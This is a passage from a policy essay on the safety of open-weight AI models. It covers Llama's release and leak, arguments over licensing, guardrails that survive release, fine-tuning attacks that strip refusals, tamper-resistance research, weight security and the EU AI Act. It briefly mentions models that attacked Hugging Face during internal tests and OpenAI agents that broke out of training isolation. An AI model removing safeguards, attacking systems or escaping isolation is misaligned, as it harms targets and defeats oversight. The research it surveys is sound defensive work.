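On 18 July Meta deliberately published the next version, Llama 2, giving away the weights and starting code for research and commercial use under a policy that prohibited certain uses (Meta, 2023). It had also red-teamed the versions it had fine-tuned for conversation. Three days later Meta joined the White House commitments, which required companies to protect *unreleased* weights from theft, so publishing weights did not violate them.

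Meta said it believed openness was safer because many developers would test the models and help fix problems. In November 2026, a senior Anthropic executive said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied with the same defence, that people can fix an open model's flaws because everyone can see them.

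The argument that public scrutiny makes open models safer is a good one for flaws that hurt the model's own user. If a model tends to write insecure code, a company that relies on it will install a better version. But a fraudster has no reason to replace a model that helps with fraud with one that refuses. Public scrutiny can therefore improve later models and honest users' copies, but it doesn't stop the people who worry regulators most from using the copies they already have.

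### What a download provides

Publishing a model's code is different from publishing its weights, though arguments about "open" AI often treat the two as the same. Meta released LLaMA's code first, and for a few days outsiders had the code without the weights. To produce the weights, they would have had to repeat the training. Training the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, which would take a single A100 chip 55 years at full speed. After the leak, they could download that model's weights (130 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight) in about three hours on a connection of 100 megabits per second.

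A rule against publishing code would therefore do little to stop the public from obtaining a large model, although published code does help a competitor that can afford to train its own.

Running a downloaded model can be expensive because the weights have to fit in fast memory. The largest LLaMA model needs six gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Rounding every weight to half a byte reduces that to two cards, usually with some loss of quality. The smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, needs about 3.5 gigabytes after rounding. Schneier and Waldo could therefore reasonably write about running models on laptops in the same spring that The Decoder judged the largest LLaMA models too expensive for the average hobbyist.

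Leading open-weight models have since grown much larger. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100 chips. A user could rent sixteen of them for $48 an hour, at an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, which might deter a casual user but not an organised gang.

Some criminals may not need to rent chips. In January 2026 researchers from two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, warned that hackers can easily take over computers on which other people run open models, according to Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. Still, running a published model requires hardware, which leaves a point of control. A company that rents out chips can ask who its customers are and close their accounts.

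### Howard's case for regulating use

Jeremy Howard made the objection most fully in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", dated 10 July 2023. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Two contributors to that paper gave him advance copies, and another, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the critique.

Howard starts from the claim that a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. To prevent misuse, a developer would have to deny everyone direct access to the model and offer only a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

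If AI becomes extremely powerful, people with the full model will have an enormous advantage over people who can only use it as a service. They can study the weights, fine-tune them and use the model to build its successor. Companies, governments and criminals would try very hard to get full access. Some would pay to train their own model, which Howard put at about $100 million. Others would use bribery, blackmail or trickery, because the weights are "just a bunch of numbers" that a thief can copy and share for free. He thought limits on computing power would fail too, since volunteers could train models together over the internet.

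Howard therefore expected licensing to divide society. The "haves" would include large companies, governments and organised crime, while law-abiding people would get only limited services. A licensing board that decided who could build the most powerful technology might become the most powerful group in the world. He thought licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI turned out to be less important, and most damaging if AI became very powerful, which is the situation its supporters designed it for.

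Howard argues that controls would be both futile and a cause of concentrated power, because they would exclude honest people and let ruthless ones through. The two claims are consistent, since the controls would still exclude some people, but the argument depends on how widely stolen weights circulate. Howard counts everyone who downloads them from hidden websites among the "haves". If downloading them is easy, the powerful group is large and only people unwilling to break the law are left out. If it is hard, the controls also keep the model from many criminals.

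Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use models and leave development alone. His main proposals were:

- legal liability for people who do harm with a model, and rules for high-risk applications such as medicine
- compulsory disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits for some connections
- published information about how developers built their models and datasets, similar to nutrition labels on food
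- better protection for likely targets and dangerous equipment

His example of the last of these was a hypothetical desktop DNA printer that could make a dangerous pathogen. He wrote that securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting the world's computers. He also wanted broad access to strong models so that experts outside a few companies could use them to find and counter threats.

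Rules on use can work without any control over the model. In early 2024, the Washington Examiner's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult* reported that the US telecommunications regulator had just used its existing rules to ban AI-generated voices in automated phone calls. The ban applies whether the caller cloned the voice with a downloaded model or a paid commercial service.

The ban is hard to enforce because the regulator has to find the caller. Liability gives a hospital or a bank strong reasons to be careful, but it has little effect on an anonymous attacker, and compensation for a pandemic would come only after the harm was done. Anderljung and colleagues similarly argue that criminals and hostile states are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries. Rules on use therefore share the weakness that Howard finds in rules on developers. Protecting equipment works better,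 because a properly secured DNA printer will not print a pathogen, whichever model designed it.

Howard also claimed that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in an internal test. He could answer that running a test is a form of use, but then regulating use would mean regulating what happens inside a developer's laboratory before release, which is much of what supporters of licensing wanted.

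The same attack provides some evidence for his argument about defence. A technology executive told Cybernews that Hugging Face had defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough. A rule that limits the best models to a few approved customers can leave a victim without them during an attack.

### The proliferation problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* bases its proliferation problem on much the same facts as this objection, but argues from them for earlier controls. Anderljung and colleagues give five examples of how quickly a capability spread, which the last column of the table classifies by route.

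| Original model | What followed | Time to spread | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (NVIDIA), which generates realistic faces | The same model | Immediate | Publication |
| LLaMA (Meta) | The same model | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | About 3 months | Imitation, by fine-tuning LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | Independent reproduction |
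| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Independent reproduction, then publication |

The paper acknowledges that its examples are not necessarily typical, and they also differ in what they gave the public. DeepMind did not publish Gopher's weights, so its work gave GPT-3's abilities to a second company but not to the public. NVIDIA publicly released StyleGAN in February 2019, and later that year people discovered fake social media accounts that used faces it had generated.

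A regulator would need a different measure for each route. The developer decides whether to publish the weights, so a law can set conditions for publication. A leak happens when someone with permission to hold the weights passes them on. A developer can make this less likely by approving fewer people or by letting researchers work with the model on the developer's servers. Theft calls for better security early on, because a thief can take the weights before the developer has finished testing the model or building safeguards.

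Independent reproduction is the hardest to prevent. Another developer trains its own model to the same level, so security at the first company doesn't help. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found that others commonly matched or beat newly announced results within one to two years, partly because many of the best models used simple methods and freely available data. A rule can delay this only if it also binds the second developer, which may be in another country.

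Good security can still make a large difference. LLaMA reached the public in about a week, and a delay of one to two years would be roughly 50 to 100 times as long. In that time, software companies could fix flaws and DNA suppliers could improve their screening. Anderljung and colleagues compare this delay to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the affected company has a fix ready.

They call openness an important public good that reduces costs, lets academics study large models and helps the public hold developers to account. They would hold back only potentially dangerous frontier models, until developers could show that releasing them was safe.

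Howard replied that no open frontier model could ever meet this standard, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose and no developer can vouch for every result. He is right that the standard could turn a delay into a permanent ban. The two sides agree on most of the facts about copying, but disagree about whether a delay of a year or two is worth the resulting concentration of power, and about who has to prove their case before a release.

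### Which guardrails survive release

The objection applies to some guardrails far more than others. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. In the tests described in University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), researchers defeated these safeguards in all 21 open-weight models they tried. The table compares each kind of guardrail on the same two questions.

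| Guardrail | Does it act before release? | Does it survive the release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, the developer builds it into the weights | Every copy has it at first, but anyone with a copy can remove it |
| Filters | No, they run while people use the model | Only if whoever runs the copy installs one |
| Text watermarks | No, software adds them as the model writes | Only if whoever runs the copy adds them |
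| Capability tests | Yes | The findings remain useful, but the developer can no longer respond by withdrawing the model |
| Compute thresholds | Yes, they can apply before training starts | Hardly, because running a copy involves no training and fine-tuning usually involves little |
| Licences | Yes, if the developer needs one to train or release the model | An agency can revoke the licence but can't remove the copies |
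| Proofs | Yes, a checker can examine a program before it runs | A proof no longer applies once someone changes the program, though hardware that demands a proof would still refuse to run it |

People who want filters and watermarks will still use them. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Businesses that run such models may have to supply their own safeguards. The two companies also advise businesses to check a cryptographic signature on the file, since someone may have altered the model and removed its safeguards. Banks will take these precautions because they don't want their own assistants to misbehave, but criminals won't.

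Releasing a model's weights also makes a mistake in a capability test much more serious. If a developer discovers after three months that its closed model can do something dangerous, it can add a filter or withdraw the model that day, ending the public's exposure. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the exposure continues indefinitely. Tests before an open release should therefore cover the modified versions other people could make, as well as the version the developer plans to publish.

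In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks and measuring the result. It published the weights after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls the approach sensible but points out that OpenAI set its own standard, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

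### How far the objection reaches

The claims about copies are correct. Meta's notice affected 403 projects on one website but could not remove copies from people's own computers. A developer also can't supervise a model that it doesn't run. But other organizations may still be able to control a copy when its developer can't. Websites can refuse to host it, a cloud company can shut down a server running it, and an employer can decide what its staff use. These controls reduce casual misuse, but they would not stop someone with suitable hardware and a private copy.

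Whether comparable models are openly available depends on the date and the capability in question. In July 2023, the claim that they were available was a forecast. Howard himself ranked the best open models with the cheaper commercial ones and below GPT-4 and Claude. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that by November 2025 new open-weight models were arriving every few weeks and were only a few months behind closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI claims that its Kimi K3 can compete with American models, according to IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*

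Even a short lag leaves a period in which only a few companies have the newest capabilities. When OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers in September 2026, the restriction was useful for as long as nobody could download an equivalent. The gap will close if another developer trains such a model and publishes it, but a law can influence the choice to publish if the developer is within its reach.

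The objection is strongest when applied to foreign developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted in 2023 that China would follow American licensing rules, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has since embraced open-weight models. Americans can download any weights that Chinese companies publish, so the limited reach of an American licence matters within the United States too.

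The objection is too broad when it treats every downloadable model as a failure of regulation. Microsoft supported licensing only for a small number of very advanced models, not for the existing ecosystem, according to Axios (2023). Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4, so its release did not show that such a licence would fail.

The objection also overlooks rules that protect the public from the developer's own mistakes. OpenAI's training systems needed better isolation in 2026 because its agents had broken out of them. Requiring that isolation would be just as useful even if every model were free to download, because a company running thousands of agents on its own chips can do damage that a hobbyist with a copy usually can't.

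A guardrail also doesn't have to stop everyone to be worthwhile. Suppose 100 people ask a closed model to help with fraud and it refuses them all. If 60 give up and 40 switch to a downloaded model, the refusals have stopped most of them. They have probably prevented less than 60% of the harm, because the people who switch are likely to be more skilled and determined. The benefit could be close to zero against a few experts planning a major attack.

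The objection is most convincing where a public model already has the same dangerous capability and the likely attackers can run it. There, stricter filters on a closed model mainly inconvenience its honest customers, and a government would do more good by securing the computers, laboratories and DNA printers that an attacker would need. The objection is least convincing for a capability that no public model has yet, because the developer can still withhold the weights.

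## Safeguards for models that anyone can download

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much the release would add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models and older tools such as web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk. For example, an open model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it too.

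### How much a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. They worked through them for attackers who use a model to search software for security flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or teams working for a state.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. Hackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.
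3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies layer their defences so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, scan their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because an operator can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a company checking its own product.
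5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer, OSS-Fuzz, to test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The estimate assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in them, and that more capable models won't upset the balance between attack and defence.

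They concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That may not hold in 2026, because the last assumption looks much weaker. An open model as skilled at hacking as OpenAI's Astra would require a new estimate of that risk.

The same six steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. Judging all open models together would obscure this difference. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not covered every step, though they stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong.

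The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best open model before it. Twenty developers in a row could each truthfully report a small marginal risk, and together they would have raised the attacker's chances by 20 points. OpenAI researchers warned of this problem in 2025 and recommended looking at absolute risk as well. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided it by leaving rivals' models out of the baseline. But a developer that uses only such a baseline may withhold a model when people can already download an equivalent, so a regulator would want to see comparisons with and without rivals' models.

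### Deciding before release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". It recommended considering staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches how people use and misuse the model before deciding whether to publish the weights. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November.

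A frontier model might go first to approved researchers and auditors, then to customers of a hosted service, and finally to the public. The developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model before that last stage. Seger and colleagues also expected some models to become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

One weakness of staged release is that customers of a hosted service can't do everything that people with the weights can. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what they try to turn it into. A patient attacker could still wait for the weights. The early stages also need good security, as the LLaMA leak showed.

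Developers have ways to give people part of a model, but none is ready to replace a full release. A developer could publish most of the model and keep some of its layers on a server, but attackers have been able to reconstruct small missing portions of small models. It could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods for this can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while leading open models have hundreds of billions.

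Seger and colleagues also wanted red-teamers to be able to fine-tune a model before its release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed almost all of the model's refusals, then trained it further in each field and let it use tools such as a web browser.

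The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

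The cybersecurity training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker might manage that many attempts while searching public code offline, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

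According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so it may have overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. It may also have underestimated the absolute risk, because a real attacker could have better data or tools than OpenAI's staff used.

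The experiment gave OpenAI much better evidence than measuring how often the released model refuses would have. But Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a refusal, because the model still has the knowledge that the refusal was hiding. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge in the first place. They came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and they filtered the training data as follows:

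1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats.
2. Software searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
3. In the strict version, the researchers removed all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of them and put harmless ones back.

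Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested the models on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had to discard many questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. In the original set, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

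On a version of the test that doesn't show the model the answer choices together, the filtered models scored about at chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, in 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text with no biology in it quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

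These attacks are still cheap. Each took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker would need material that is more dangerous and harder to find. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, so their view is plausible but untested.

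Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, blocked these answers. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A person who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. However, Casper and colleagues point out that experts search better than novices, and that the same may be true of models.

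The evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing almost everything on a subject, so this result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. It does show that a regulator can learn very little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data, without further details.

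Later research supports filtering out broad fields of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges filtering more effective for this than against narrower behaviours, but warns of high costs and filtering errors. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models, even though they might have been expected to piece together missing facts more easily. The same paper describes filtering as the usual safeguard for open biology models. For example, the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

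Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly pushing the model away from the unwanted subject, in this case medicine, while it was learning everything else. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to reach the level of an unfiltered model. That is a large gain, though it was measured on a small model.

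All these models are far below the frontier. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train (estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND), or about 1/440 of the EU's threshold. Filtering is also harder in cybersecurity, because knowing how to attack a system is closely tied to knowing how to defend it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore ranks data filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

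### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model from the start. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect a finished one, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their method, called TAR, first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an existing technique. It then repeats these steps 750 times:

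1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
2. Measure how much the attacked model has recovered.
3. Adjust the weights of the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping its performance on other subjects as close as possible to what it was.

The researchers then tried up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly. Guessing gives 25%.

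| Subject of the questions | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical threats | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cyber-attacks | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR protected models much better than earlier methods did, but it lowered their scores on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would publish a model so much worse than its competitors. TAR was also weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect a model's refusals instead of suppressing knowledge, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

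Other researchers have since found such defences weaker than their inventors claimed. Casper and colleagues write that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps or examples, but that the best independently confirmed result for safeguards added after training is several hundred steps. Inventors also choose different attacks and measurements, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running a common set of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Research on tamper-resistant training continues, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), but the method is not yet something a regulator could require.

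### What a few months are worth

If safeguards can't last indefinitely, a developer can still gain time by keeping a new capability closed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 ranged from six to 12 months, but the methods differed, so the figures don't show how fast the gap is closing.

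The four months before open models catch up with closed ones is long enough for some defensive work. Suppose a new closed model can find 600 serious flaws in a company's software, and the company can fix 40 a week. The company would finish in 15 weeks, about two weeks before an open model could find the same flaws. Customers would still have to install the fixes, and a hospital that updates its systems twice a year could remain exposed for months.

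The head start also depends on when defenders get the closed model. With a four-month lag, defenders who get it a month before its public launch have five months, while those who have to wait three months for approval have one month left. OpenAI's staggered release of Astra's cyber functions reduces the immediate risk of misuse but shortens the defenders' head start.

The lag between closed and open models could be shorter or longer for a particular dangerous skill than the general average. Comparisons of released models also miss any model that a company is still using only internally. If an open model matches a closed one on a set of tests, that doesn't show that criminals can afford to run it, or how good it would become after they fine-tuned it. The lag could also grow if the leading publishers of weights stopped publishing them, or vanish if someone stole the weights of a new closed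 model.

### Controls outside the model

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker has. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. An attacker can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Screening needs updating as AI improves, and a delay allows time for that work. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers had kept the details private while they worked with suppliers on a fix, which then caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

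Websites that distribute models can remove the most harmful versions. Kapoor and colleagues thought stopping the spread of general image models was infeasible, but that cracking down on versions tailored to make sexual images of real people was feasible and justified. A determined user could make another version, but many people who would misuse a ready-made one don't know how to make their own. Hosts first have to find these versions among a very large number of uploads, and Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to do so reliably. Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether one model descends from another, which could help hosts trace altered copies.

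Which safeguards a cloud company can apply depends on what it sells. A company that runs an open model for its customers knows which model they are using, so it can add filters and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out chips usually sees less of what runs on them.

### Protecting weights before release

Staged release and delay both fail if someone steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop at each.

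| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | The leading state hacking agencies, in ordinary operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for dishonest employees. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its servers, because weights are much larger than the text sent to customers. At one megabyte per second, copying a 671-gigabyte model would take almost eight days, which would give security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits with its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

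RAND considered level 5 out of reach for now. A company can aim for level 3 by itself, which would keep a new model from most criminals. But the weaknesses OpenAI found in its own research systems in 2026 show that even leading companies can't take good security for granted.

### Defensive uses of open models

Withholding weights also hinders defenders. Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally and to repeat experiments, which they can't do once a company retires a closed model. A closed model's filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulating how people spread abuse online. The work on lasting safeguards itself relied on open models. Tamirisa and colleagues could test TAR because Meta had published Llama 3, and O'Brien and colleagues used a later Llama model to write their list of suspicious terms.

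Seger and colleagues doubted that openness would favour defenders as much in AI as it has in ordinary software. Programmers can often fix a software bug quickly once someone finds it. Flaws in a model take more time and money to study and are less straightforward to fix, and many users never install the fixes. This is a good argument about flaws in the model itself, but it doesn't apply to defenders who use a model to protect something else.

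Open models can help defenders investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face reportedly found in the July 2026 attack. Investigators can run them on their own machines, so they don't have to send another company logs that may contain passwords and customers' data. They also avoid a provider's filters, which may block a request to analyse malicious code because it looks like a request to write some. A developer that keeps its best model closed can partly make up for lacking these advantages by approving defenders in advance, since a company under attack can't wait weeks for access.

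## How laws treat openly released models

Lawmakers heard the objection about downloadable models within months of the LLaMA leak. By late 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier laws in California and New York banned publishing weights. They mostly placed duties on developers before release, and the EU exempted some open models from part of the paperwork. China, the source of many leading open-weight models, had proposed export licences for its most capable ones.

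### The disputes of 2023

On 6 June 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who proposed licensing AI developers later that year, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed LLaMA's risks before releasing it and what it had done since the leak to limit the damage. As an example of the danger, they said that LLaMA had written a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, which ChatGPT had refused to write. They thought that, at least for the time being, companies could update and control a centralised model more effectively than an open one.

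The comparison was a little unfair, because LLaMA was a research model that Meta had not trained to refuse such requests. Meta added refusal training to the chat versions of Llama 2, which it published six weeks later. But users could remove that training, so the senators' point about control still holds. Their letter had no legal force, and Meta still moved from a restricted release of LLaMA to a public release of Llama 2.

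Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its more than 70 initial signatories included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted governments to support independent research, help regulators monitor large systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the market.

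Few supporters of licensing held the view that the signatories of the Mozilla statement attacked. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, wanted to hold back only frontier models that might be dangerous, and valued openness for the rest. The statement also did not address what a developer should do if tests showed a model was too dangerous to publish.

The dispute in the European Union had more direct consequences, because negotiators were already finishing a law. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, including open-source ones. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy opposed any such binding rules, and a negotiating meeting broke down. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the risk lay in applications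 of AI rather than in the technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it. They proposed no penalties at first.

France and Germany each had a national company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had published the weights of its first model in September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the Act to remain a law on product safety and compared language models to programming languages. On this view, a company that builds a medical chatbot should be responsible for the chatbot's safety, as it would be for any other program it wrote. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held a stake in Mistral, also lobbied against strict rules.

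The analogy to a programming language is imperfect because a foundation model may contain hidden knowledge of how to make a weapon, and a small company that builds on the model can't inspect how the developer trained it. Some duties only make sense for the developer, because only the developer has the information. The negotiators agreed in December on light duties for all general-purpose models, heavier ones for the most capable, and a partial exemption for open-source models. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model whose weights it kept private, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard it argue for European openness.

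### What the EU exempts

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties:

1. keep technical documentation for regulators
2. give companies that build on the model the information they need
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a summary of the training data

Under the EU AI Act, providers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give information to developers who build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, because people who download the weights can't tell what the model was trained on.

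To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission explained these conditions in guidelines published in July 2025. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) notes that the guidelines also set 10^23 FLOP as the indicative level at which a model counts as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or restricts companies with very many users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama does not qualify, although it is an open-weight model.

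The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider then has all the duties it would have if the model were closed.

Correcting a model after publication is much harder. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open model can delete its own files, ask hosting sites to do the same and publish a repaired version, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. A recital says that early notification is especially valuable for models that will be released as open-source, because ensuring compliance may be harder after release. Providers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can be well before training ends.

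The rules also place few duties on people who modify a downloaded model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider with their own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold sensibly exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, but it also means that someone who removes the safeguards takes on no duties under this part of the Act.

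### The American choice to watch and wait

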